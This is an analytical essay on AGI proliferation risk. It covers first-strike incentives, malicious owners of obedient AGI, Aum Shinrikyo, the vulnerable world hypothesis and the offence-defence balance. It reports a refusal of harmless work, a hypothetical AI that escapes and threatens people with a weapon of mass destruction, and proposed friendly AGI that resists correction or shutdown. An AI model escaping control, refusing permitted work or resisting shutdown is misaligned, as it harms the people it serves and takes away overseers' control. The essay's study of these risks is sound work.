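An AGI owner need not face a strict prisoner's dilemma, because he might well prefer peace if he felt sure that nobody else would strike. But he can't be sure, and the more rivals he has, the less sure he can be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lasting peace is worth 1 to each owner and being struck is worth 0. Striking first is worth 0.5, since even the winner would lose a great deal. Each rival has a 1% probability of striking in the period.

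With 5 holders, each has 4 rivals, and the chance that none of them strikes is 0.99^4, or 96%. Waiting is therefore worth 0.96, compared with 0.5 for striking. With 100 holders, each has 99 rivals, and the chance that none of them strikes is 0.99^99, or 37%. Waiting is then worth 0.37, so the larger number of rivals makes striking the better choice, even though no holder has become greedier or more violent.

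The number of holders at which waiting stops paying depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Value of striking first (peace = 1) | Most holders at which waiting pays, if each rival strikes with probability 1% | The same, if the probability is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 693 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 2,302 |

A million holders would be as safe as the five in the example only if each had about a one in 25 million chance of striking.

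The illustration makes several assumptions that favour Herd's conclusion:

- A first strike always succeeds (Herd says only that it probably does).
- Every holder is equally able to win, including someone with very few chips.
- Nobody sees a strike coming, and nobody can retaliate afterwards.
- The holders can't make agreements that bind them.
- Each holder cares only about his own result and gives no weight to the people he would kill.

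It also assumes that the rivals decide independently, which could make the estimated risk too high or too low. The illustration understates the risk in one way, by counting a single period without a strike as lasting peace. If each of the same five holders had the same 1% chance of striking in every period, one of them would more likely than not have struck by the fourteenth. Herd thinks that a handful of governments could survive for a while, but not indefinitely.

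The 1% figure also needs an explanation. With five holders, a sensible owner gains by waiting, so the risk has to come from accidents, misjudgements or people who aren't sensible. With 100 holders, a sensible owner who believes the 1% figure has a reason to strike. Once the others realise this, they should expect the true figure to be much higher. Fear could therefore cause a war that almost nobody wanted, as in the spiral between two governments that AI Frontiers describes.

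Equal ability is probably the most doubtful assumption for small actors, because the laboratories have so much more computing power. People who can't win aren't real players in Herd's game, however many of them there are. Herd's argument therefore depends on a hidden AGI being able to improve itself enough to catch up with much larger rivals, by building its own factories if necessary. The argument about undeterred terrorists doesn't depend on Herd being right, because a terrorist doesn't have to win.

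### The objections to Herd's game, and his replies

A commenter on Herd's post pointed out that two of his claims conflict. Herd says that the first holder of AGI will struggle to carry out a pivotal act that stops everyone else, but that later, whoever attacks first wins. If an attack can defeat everyone and keep them from building new AGIs, the first holder could have done that already, when there were fewer rivals. If it can't, the winner will soon face new rivals, and striking first isn't worth much.

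Herd replied that a pivotal act can succeed and still be very difficult. When AI improves slowly, the first holder has no miraculous weapons and would have to sabotage other projects by hacking, then watch the whole world for new projects. The attempt could be bloody and might start a nuclear war. The people in charge may lack the nerve and put it off until it would be even bloodier. He added that the worst person to hold AGI might be the one who carries out the pivotal act.

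This answers part of the objection. A cautious company that could stop everyone else might decide not to, and the more holders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will be less scrupulous. But Herd still has to explain why a later holder, with more rivals to defeat, could win. Better weapons might explain it, but the rivals' defences will have improved too, and it isn't obvious which will have improved more.

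Another commenter thought that more AGI holders might make the world safer, because everyone else has a reason to unite against an aggressor, and saw no sign that each new nuclear state had made things worse. Herd finds the nuclear record less reassuring, since we have survived so far "with only nine participants". He does have some hope that a small number of AGI holders with similar values might cooperate to prevent further AGIs or monitor everyone else.

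Adding such an alliance to the illustration can make waiting the better choice again. Suppose the alliance defeats some share of all strikes, a defeated strike does no lasting harm, and a defeated striker ends up with nothing. With 100 holders, the alliance needs to defeat about 15% of strikes for waiting to be the better choice. With 1,000 holders, it needs to defeat about 78%. A larger alliance would presumably be stronger, so the commenter could be right even at 1,000. However, the alliance has to survive the strike and know who launched it. The assumption of no lasting harm is also hard to meet if the weapon is a contagious disease.

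A third objection is that every owner will have an extremely intelligent adviser. Even an AI that simply follows orders should warn its owner when an order will lead to disaster. If all the advisers see that a fight would be ruinous and that some form of cooperation would leave everyone better off, they will recommend cooperating. Herd agrees that AGIs might find better ways to cooperate than people have, and hopes they will. But at the end of the discussion he wrote that none of the suggestions seemed workable to him. His remaining hope was that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would find the danger so obvious that they would stop AGI from spreading.

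Good advice would prevent some wars, especially those that start because a government misjudges its rival. It helps less in the version of the illustration with 100 holders, where striking is the better choice for each owner. An honest adviser that serves only its owner's interests would have to tell him so, unless it could arrange an agreement that the other 99 would keep. Warning an owner that his order will cause a disaster also won't change his mind if he wants one.

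## Individuals whose AI does what they want

An intent-aligned AGI reliably does what its owner wants. Most people would use one for harmless tasks, such as doing their taxes, but it would work just as reliably for someone who wants to kill a great many people. Without intent alignment, that person's AGI might misunderstand him or pursue some aim of its own, and either could ruin his plan. Solving intent alignment would remove these sources of failure for him as well as for every other owner.

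Whether obedient AGI makes the world safer overall depends a lot on how many owners there are. If there are five careful owners, the main danger is probably that an AGI escapes their control, so obedience removes most of the danger. But among ten million owners, a few will want to do something terrible, and an obedient AGI will help them do it.

There are still good reasons to build obedient AGI first. "Follow instructions" is easier to specify than good values, which people disagree about. An owner can also tell an obedient AGI to stop if they see it about to make a mistake, whereas an AGI that acts on its own idea of the good might carry on if its makers got that idea slightly wrong. Some people who favour this order hope that obedient AGI will help them work out how to build value-aligned AGI. But the world has to get through the period in between, which gets harder as more people have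 obedient AGI.

### Crimes without helpers

Very large crimes have usually taken more than one person, and every helper is a risk to the person in charge. A helper can refuse, tell someone else, or reveal the plan by accident. If a plot needs ten helpers and each has an independent 20% chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With two helpers, it is 64%.

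The plotter also has to find these people. If one person in a million shares his wish, asking around is more likely to get him reported to the police than to find him an accomplice.

An obedient AGI could replace many of the helpers a person would otherwise need, such as programmers, planners and scientific advisers. It can't replace people who do physical work unless robots are good enough by then, but it might hire people who don't know what they are working on and would therefore have less to report. People who study coups worry about the same loss of helpers, because a leader with loyal AI needs fewer soldiers.

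Needing helpers also limits who can attempt such a crime. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, had the motive but lacked the ability. He recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that no evidence has emerged that he had any. Most people with the ability have years of training, a job and colleagues who would notice something odd, and very few of them want to kill thousands of strangers.

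Dario Amodei worries that AI will let people kill on a large scale without the training this used to require. In a passage from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that most individual attackers are disturbed, unpredictable and irrational. He thinks the unskilled ones might have gained the most from "AI making it much easier to kill many people". Biological attacks worry him most because they could be so destructive and are so hard to defend against. He also cites evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, so people who want to kill are not always unskilled.

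All this applies fully only to people who have their own copy of a model, because an AGI that a company runs as a service can still refuse to help them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult had also spent years working on biological weapons but, as far as anyone can tell, harmed nobody with them.

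Much of what outsiders know about this comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with insiders, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early part of that research, describes a group with most of what a terrorist would want. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would avert, but later decided that they should hasten it.

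Aum also casts doubt on the idea that helpers are a reliable safeguard. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, and many of the ordinary members who helped probably didn't know what they were helping with. When one disillusioned follower tried to leave in 1989, the cult killed him. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made leaving harder, because the members had incriminated themselves. Asahara recruited people who were interested in yoga and spirituality and changed them gradually, so he didn't have to find people who already wanted to end the world.

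The group's size didn't lead to its discovery in time either. Neighbours complained to the police about a foul smell from one of its buildings. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground.

So why did the biological programme fail? Bleek thinks that so many things went wrong that fixing one would not have been enough. An obedient AGI would remove some of the obstacles better than others:

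- **Poor judgement.** Cult members were fascinated by plasma guns and by mirrors miles across that would float in space, and several went to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. An AGI could have told them which ideas were hopeless. But if Asahara had insisted on the earthquake machine, an obedient AGI would have worked on that too.
- **Missing knowledge.** The head of the programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor, yet they lacked the right specialism. An AGI could supply any specialism that exists in writing.
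- **Missing practical skill.** Some laboratory skills come from practice and are hard to put into words. An AGI can coach a beginner, but how far coaching can replace practice is something only trials can settle.
- **Fear of the police.** The cult avoided ordinary suppliers because someone might trace the orders. When the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. An AGI would not make materials untraceable or neighbours less curious, although a smaller group would attract less attention.

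Aum is a single, very strange case, and it doesn't show that biological terrorism is nearly impossible. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and incompetent groups would gain the most from a competent adviser. Aum also kept trying after repeated failures, so one determined holder of AGI might make several attempts.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered this. Szilard would want to keep it secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. The government could ban physics, but the physicists who lost their jobs would try to guess why. It could confiscate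 glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy one city after another.

In the real world, nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Szilard didn't know that when he had the idea, and Bostrom concludes that we were lucky. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

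His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

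1. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that over 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
3. People have very diverse motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers several possible solutions, including far more intensive policing, but none is pleasant.

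A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. In one of his variations, five semi-skilled people must work for a year to build a single small nuclear bomb, and he thinks most cities might survive that. In another, the same group can release a disease that kills billions after a year's work. He expects civilisation would then last a few years at most, because only one group has to succeed.

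An AGI might let one person do a project that would otherwise take five, or cut a year's work to a month. It could then leave the world vulnerable to a weapon that nobody had thought easy to make, without anyone inventing a new weapon, and even though the AGI is not itself a bomb made of glass and batteries. The thought experiment can't establish whether any such weapon exists.

It also matters who these few people are. Bostrom suggests that people might destroy a city out of ideological hatred, for revenge, in an extortion plot that goes wrong, because of a delusion, or to see what happens. The philosopher Émile Torres has listed types of people who might go further and kill everyone. They include believers who want to bring on the end times, radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without us, moral theorists who would end suffering by ending life, and lone killers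 with a grudge against humanity.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment, but this is a guess. The number who want to kill everyone must be smaller, because some people who would destroy a city, such as extortionists, need survivors to pay them. It probably isn't zero, as the case of Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, shows.

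### People who mean well

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits. He reportedly said that they "could do little harm" and might provide "a touch of home". The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one person doing it was enough to cause the damage.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each do something that affects everyone, and each relies on his own judgement. The most optimistic person then decides for all the others. As the number of people grows, the most optimistic one is likely to be more optimistic, and more likely to be wrong.

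In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and he acts if his estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

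In a very large group, someone is likely to support even a terrible idea. If the true value is −5, only about one person in 3.5 million would mistakenly judge it to be positive, so a group of four would almost never include such a person. The chance is 25% for a group of a million and 94% for ten million. These figures rely on a normal distribution, which is much less trustworthy at such extremes. They also assume that people make mistakes independently, but real mistakes have common causes, such as a bad article that everyone has read.

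Bostrom and colleagues give several examples, including gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population and might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. Today a person who wanted to release one would need the help of many laboratory colleagues, several of whom would question whether it was wise. Someone whose AGI did all the colleagues' work could release it without their agreement. Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. If twenty developers have equally dangerous models, small actors will get one even if only one developer publishes its weights.

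Bostrom and colleagues propose that people be less willing to act alone when others could have acted and didn't. In one version of their model, where the average action has a value of zero, each of four people should act only if he estimates the action's value to be above 1. An obedient AGI might help here. A well-meaning owner wants to avoid a disaster, so he would want to hear that forty other people had the same idea and dropped it. This assumes that the AGI can find out about them, and they may have kept the idea to themselves.

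### How often someone would succeed

A rough calculation shows how the number of holders affects the risk. Let H be the number of people who hold an obedient AGI, a the number of serious attempts per holder per year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successes per year is

rate = H × a × s

and the chance of at least one success in t years is

1 − e^(−rate × t)

Suppose 10 million holders together make an average of one attempt a year, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successes is then 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one success in ten years is 63%. With 1 million holders, the same rate of attempts per holder and the same chance of success, the expected number is 0.01 a year and the ten-year chance is about 10%.

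*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a similar model to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can destroy it. If E people can destroy it and each has a probability P of doing so in a given year, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. In the example with 10 million holders, only a tenth of the attempts succeed, so P is one in 100 million and the median survival time is seven years. With 1 million holders, it is seventy years.

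These estimates depend on inputs that nobody has measured, and they vary too widely with those inputs to serve as forecasts. Sotos cites a guess by an earlier writer, Cooper, that P is one in 10 million a year. At that rate, if 10 million people were able to destroy civilisation, half of all civilisations would be gone in about eight months. But if the attempt rate and the chance of success in the example are both ten times too high, the risk over ten years falls from 63% to 1%.

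History is a poor guide to how many people would attempt a chemical attack if AI gave them the skill. Zuckerberg points out in Meta's essay that bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. This is evidence that few people want to do it, but most people who might have wanted to lacked the skill, so they don't appear in the record. Money also isn't the only motive, since Aum Shinrikyo didn't make sarin for profit.

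The formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, an assumption Sotos states for his own model too. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that no attack of this kind can work and a 10% chance that every attempt works. Each attempt still has a 10% chance of success as far as anyone knows beforehand, but with one attempt a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is about 10%, not 63%, and extra holders barely raise it. The truth is probably between these two cases, because some obstacles are the same for everyone and others depend on the attacker.

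Attempts can also affect one another. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easily made nuclear bomb, everybody would know it was an option and more people would try. But a failed attack might frighten governments into improving their defences.

The calculation is more useful for working out what share of attempts defenders would have to stop. To keep the risk below 1% over ten years, with 10 million holders and the same attempt rate, they would have to stop all but one attempt in 1,000. With a billion holders, which is fewer than Zuckerberg has in mind, it would be all but one in 100,000. That might be possible for some kinds of attack, but even a 99% success rate, which would make a police force the best in history at preventing murder, would be far too low here.

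Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of people who want to attack, would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. Suppose that devastation might take anywhere from one willing attacker to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. There are six such ranges, and halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of one, so it prevents devastation in about 5% of cases. In the rest, either enough attackers remain after halving or there were too few to begin with. Halving lowers the risk from 63% to 39% in the 10-million example because that example happens to fall where halving helps.

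### AI that says no

Zuckerberg's idea of alignment is close to the kind that causes the problem. In Meta's essay, he says that an agent should share a person's goals and values, not the company's. He complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. The complaint is fair, since hardly anyone wants an assistant that refuses requests like that.

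Stopping a murderous owner depends on the legal and safety boundaries on agents, and Zuckerberg says little in the essay about how these would work. He argues that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, alignment to individuals' interests will have been solved, and that this should be enough to establish the checks that keep us safe. But each user mostly checks whether the agent serves him, so a murderer whose agent served him well would have no complaints.

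Meta also wants laboratories to help the police find people who misuse their systems, but a laboratory couldn't report anything that happened in the private mode Zuckerberg proposes. Preventing misuse in that mode would depend almost entirely on the model refusing harmful requests.

If refusals stopped nine in ten attempts, they would lower the rate as much as removing nine in ten holders. They would work best against the people Amodei describes, who have no skills and may give up when the model refuses. But a holder who has downloaded the weights can often train the refusals away. An unskilled person can't do that himself, but he can download a modified version if someone else has posted one. The person who posts it may mean no harm and may only want a model that doesn't lecture him about topics such as standardised tests.

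A cleverer AI might do better than refuse. Some of the people on Bostrom's list are deluded or in despair, and a patient AGI that knew its owner well might persuade him to wait a week or see a doctor, as friends sometimes do. A strictly obedient AGI would have no reason to try, since it takes its owner's aim as given. Its makers could tell it to serve what he would want if he were calm and well informed, but that is a step away from obedience, and an owner who disliked this could look for an AGI without the feature. The feature also wouldn't work on someone like Asahara, who was calm enough to run an organisation for a decade.

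The philosopher Simon Friederich rejects intent alignment as the goal because he argues that AGI which always does what its operators want would give them so much power that, in time, someone would almost certainly use it catastrophically. He suggests that liberal democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should develop it over generations to live in symbiosis with people without serving as anyone's obedient tool. This avoids the problem of the murderous owner, because no one could rely on the AGI to do whatever they wanted. It is still hard to say who should shape the AGI's values in the early years, and Zuckerberg would surely call the result centralised dogma.

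An AGI with its own values also brings back the unilateralist's curse. If each of a million value-aligned AGIs is allowed to take drastic action when it thinks that is best, the most mistaken of them could do great harm. If they are copies of one model, they may all make the same mistake. Letting an AGI refuse is much safer than letting it intervene, because an AGI that wrongly refuses to help with a school letter leaves the world about as it was.

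## Whether defenders with more resources can hold off small attackers

The main reply to the argument about small actors is that even if a few owners order their AGIs to kill people, the police, the army and large companies will have AGI too, and far more of it. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg compares this advantage to the one the police and the military already have over citizens in weapons and intelligence-gathering. He expects extra computing power to give defenders "significantly more intelligence from the same models".

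How much an advantage in resources helps defenders depends on what they have to protect. A government might have 10,000 times as much AI as an attacker, but 100,000 places to guard, such as reservoirs, stadiums and electrical substations. If the government divides its AI evenly among them and the attacker concentrates all of his on one reservoir, he has ten times as much AI there as the government.

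Defenders often do better with software. A company that repairs a flaw in a popular program can send the repair to a billion machines for little more than it costs to send it to one, so it keeps its whole 10,000-fold advantage. Vaccines fall in between, because researchers design a vaccine only once but somebody must make and deliver a dose for each person.

The total resources on each side therefore don't determine who wins. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that a single AI system can favour attack in one area and defence in another. It makes more sense to assess each form of attack separately.

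### Three questions about a form of conflict

Eli Tyre, who has written about when a pivotal act would be necessary, suggests three questions to ask about any form of conflict between AIs:

1. Does it favour attack over defence?
2. Does it favour intelligence over material resources?
3. Is it cheap to start?

He illustrates the second question with a battle between two drone fleets, each commanded by an AI, where one AI is 50% smarter than the other. He asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI would need to make the fight even. Drone combat favours resources if a few extra would be enough, and intelligence if that AI would need a thousand times as many drones.

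The third question is how much the weapon costs to make in absolute terms. Nuclear weapons strongly favour attack, since a country can do little about incoming missiles except threaten to retaliate, but they are so hard to make that only nine states have them. Governments have some chance of enforcing a ban on a weapon that is expensive and conspicuous to make, but very little if anyone can make it quietly for a few hundred dollars, which is how Tyre describes the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's scenario.

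Tyre concludes that ordinary defence will struggle if some form of conflict favours either attack or intelligence and can be started with few resources or without attracting much notice. If no such form exists, many well-behaved AIs could defeat even the most powerful system in the world, provided it isn't too far ahead of the next best and the AIs don't collude. He thinks such a form of conflict probably exists.

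Tyre was thinking of a superintelligence at war with humanity, and his second question has a different answer for a small actor. A group that relies on published models has less capable AI and fewer chips than the government, so a contest that rewards intelligence would favour the government. Unless the group has stolen a leading model or secretly improved its own, the danger comes mainly from attacks that take few resources and are hard to defend against. This worry is narrower than Tyre's, but giving defenders better models does less to reduce it.

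### Choosing where to attack

An attacker can look for the one form of conflict that favours attack, while defenders have to be ready for all of them. If nine forms out of ten favour defence, the attacker will use the tenth. Tyre calls this adverse selection, and it makes the average balance between attack and defence nearly irrelevant.

New technology also keeps changing the options open to attackers and defenders. In Tyre's example, the phalanx dominated war until the stirrup let mounted knights brace themselves as they charged, and knights dominated until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. He expects AI scientists to shorten this cycle to months. If each new generation of AI had, to use an invented figure, a 5% chance of making some cheap and unstoppable attack possible, the chance of at least one such attack becoming possible within twenty generations would be 64%.

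One of Tyre's readers objected that very few weapons have strongly favoured attack. Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine but still failed to defeat it quickly. An advantage in one part of a war may also not decide who wins. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost.

Tyre says he is unsure what to make of this. One of his replies is that conquerors usually want to take a country, not annihilate it, and that Russia's nuclear weapons would be enough if it only wanted to destroy Ukraine. He also suspects that the examples that come to mind are biased, because wars in which one side has an overwhelming advantage either don't happen or end very quickly.

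The first reply seems right, and it matters even more for small actors. Russia had to win on one front after another and then hold what it took, while someone who wants to kill a million people has to succeed only once, in a place and by a method he chooses. The war in Ukraine is decent evidence that a small group would struggle to rule the world, but little evidence that it couldn't cause a catastrophe.

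Broader arguments from history have the same problem. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes, citing war deaths as part of his evidence. But the number of deaths also depends on how often people fight and what they want, so a steady death rate among states that mostly want territory is weak evidence about people who want to kill.

### The single domain theorem

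In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin turn the selection argument into what they call the single domain theorem. If attackers can win in just one domain, and that win is enough for a takeover, the entire defence fails. Their hypothetical example is an AI that escapes, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again unless people obey.

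Barten and Martin present the theorem as a limit on the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect defences each stop some of the attacks that the others miss. If three defences each independently miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But this works only if the attack has to pass through all of them, and even an excellent propaganda filter does not protect a country against a virus.

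The theorem is true almost by definition, and the hard part is deciding which victories are "enough". Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has said that one domain favouring attack isn't by itself a failure. Fraud with stolen card numbers probably favours the thief, for instance, but banks can reverse payments and absorb the losses. This is compatible with the theorem, because stolen card numbers aren't enough to take over the world. Barten and Martin think an incredibly deadly bioweapon plausibly is enough. The argument about small actors doesn't require a victory to lead to a takeover.

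They also estimate the present balance in six domains, and what advanced AI might add on each side:

| Domain | Balance today | What AI might give attackers | What AI might give defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid creation of new pathogens | Rapid detection, widely spread production of treatments, perhaps vaccines that spread by themselves |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | Discovery and use of software flaws, AI that copies itself | Mathematical proofs that code is secure, automatic repairs, safer hardware |
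| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Propaganda on a huge scale | Verification of claims, tools against manipulation |
| Persuasion of one person | Unclear, depends on context | Arguments tailored to that person's weaknesses | AI advisers that recognise manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | More capable drones, new weapons | Surveillance, stronger infrastructure, defensive lasers |
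| Economic niches | Uncertain | Legal and illegal ways to gather resources | Filling the niches first |

None of the six is rated as favouring defence. But Barten and Martin call the assessments speculative, and Barten says AI helped with parts of the post. The ratings also leave out how much richer a defender would need to be, and a government can often afford a defence that costs far more than the attack.

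The list of what might change the ratings is probably more useful than the ratings themselves. In biology, Barten and Martin are unsure whether defenders can detect a new pathogen as fast as attackers can make one, and whether the public and the law would accept a self-spreading vaccine. In computer security, much depends on how quickly people install the fixes that AI makes available.

### What happens when both sides grow

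AI will increase what attackers and defenders can do at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this can change the outcome of an attack even if the ratio between the two sides stays the same. If an attack costing $3 million just overcomes a defence costing $1 million, the attack needed to overcome a $2 million defence need not cost $6 million, although a common definition of the offence-defence balance implies that it should.

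They give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good, because an attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective. In 1940 Germany defeated France by getting around the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications that France hadn't extended along the Belgian border, apparently in large part because of the cost. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been safer.

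Their model of computer security works in a similar way. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and neither can find more than N. The defender repairs everything he finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed. The expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws, and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

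| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, and more effort by both sides helps the attacker. It starts to help the defender once the defender has found over half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of a ground invasion, where attackers can mass their troops at weak points until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front. They think drone swarms may also follow this pattern, but missile defence probably does not.

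The software model also applies to a small attacker facing a defender with far more resources. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, of which the attacker finds 5 and the defender finds 500. The defender has done a hundred times as much work, but the attacker can still expect to have 2.5 usable flaws. If the defender finds 990, which takes only about twice as much work as finding 500, the attacker's expectation drops to 0.05. A large advantage in resources is therefore of limited use to the defender until it is enough to find nearly every flaw, at which point it becomes extremely useful.

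A defender who finds nearly every flaw in a system may still not be able to hold off many small attackers. Suppose the system has 1,000 flaws and the defender finds all but 10. If 10,000 small groups each find 5 flaws at random, each flaw the defender missed will be found by about 50 groups. A defender facing only five such groups could tolerate a few gaps, but one facing 10,000 has to assume that someone will find each of them.

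The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which may make the defender's position look worse than it would be. Automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would favour the defender. The overlap could be large if small actors are using models that defenders have already had for six months. Other assumptions make the defender's position look better. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, though programmers add them every day, and it treats finding a flaw as the same as repairing it on every machine.

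Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They think the balance would "decisively favor defense" if defenders ever find large majorities of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to do something close to this for software, and the model is a respectable argument that he is right about the long run. But under that model, there may first be a bad period when AI has made both sides better at finding flaws but defenders haven't yet found half of them.

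The model applies less clearly to biology. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and a defender can hope to find and fix them all, but nobody can develop a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen in advance. Defenders would need measures that work against many pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air.

### Why good AGIs may be held back

Defenders may also be unable or unwilling to use everything they have. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, because attack may be easier than defence, the good AGIs may lack resources, or people may not trust them enough to let them act. In some cases, the only effective defence may be to prevent the bad AGI from existing.

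Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He considers three extreme options more feasible: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, friendly AGI that acts against bad AGI and doesn't let people correct it or switch it off, and an enormous defence system that people build after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He doesn't think any of these is likely to happen either.

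He is writing about AGI that has escaped human control. When the opponent is a small group, the shortage of resources matters less, but the problem of trust remains. Suppose a government's AGI warns that someone is preparing an attack and asks for permission to search every private computer in the country. A decent government would probably refuse, and would usually be right to, but the attacker's AGI needs only the attacker's permission, which it already has.

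*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes a similar point about the law. Defensive AI that obeys its owners has to stay within the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. Barten and Martin remark that LeCun's good AI may therefore not be allowed to stop the bad AI. They describe five legal forms that a defensive AI could take:

- A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few rights outside them.
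- The police have wider powers, but only on their own state's territory and only after someone has broken a law.
- An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but usually not against its own citizens.
- A security service can operate secretly in both places, also at the risk of escalation if someone finds out.
- A "sovereign" AI, which has taken over the functions of a state or closely advises its leader, can do anything the constitution allows.

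An attacker's AI can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. If an owner sincerely believes his AI would run the world better, and the AI breaks no law while it gathers power, nobody has the right to stop it. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but Barten and Martin worry that the looser rules would themselves threaten citizens.

They acknowledge that obeying the law has advantages too. A lawful defender can borrow money, hire openly, ask other governments for help and expect the public to believe its warnings. Police forces catch most murderers with these advantages, even though they must follow rules that murderers ignore. The legal handicap is probably most serious before an attack, when a group may have done no more than download a model and ask it questions. Legislators can make some preparations illegal, as many already have with the possession of dangerous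 pathogens. The police could then legally intervene, but they would still have to know about the group.

### Defensive acceleration

If the balance in a domain favours attack, people can try to change it. Buterin proposed this in a 2023 essay, and the approach is now called defensive acceleration. People would deliberately speed up technologies that help defenders, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, describes the essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension, such as going faster and maximising safety.

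The idea of defensive acceleration has spread well beyond Buterin. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme is explicitly meant to advance it in biology. The essay also quotes Amodei, who thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance in biology towards defence.

Like other kinds of defence, the technologies Buterin has in mind would work even against attackers whom threats can't deter. They also don't require anyone to have a monopoly on AI.

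Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds software flaws can help a programmer fix them or a thief exploit them, so speeding up its development helps defence only if the programmer gets it first or uses it better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that help attackers while also strengthening the use of AI in defence. Zuckerberg agrees with strengthening defence and partly agrees with delaying access. He wants the government to see new models early and accepts that it might have an advantage in using them for some period, but he also says that even a one-month delay to American releases could put American leadership at risk.

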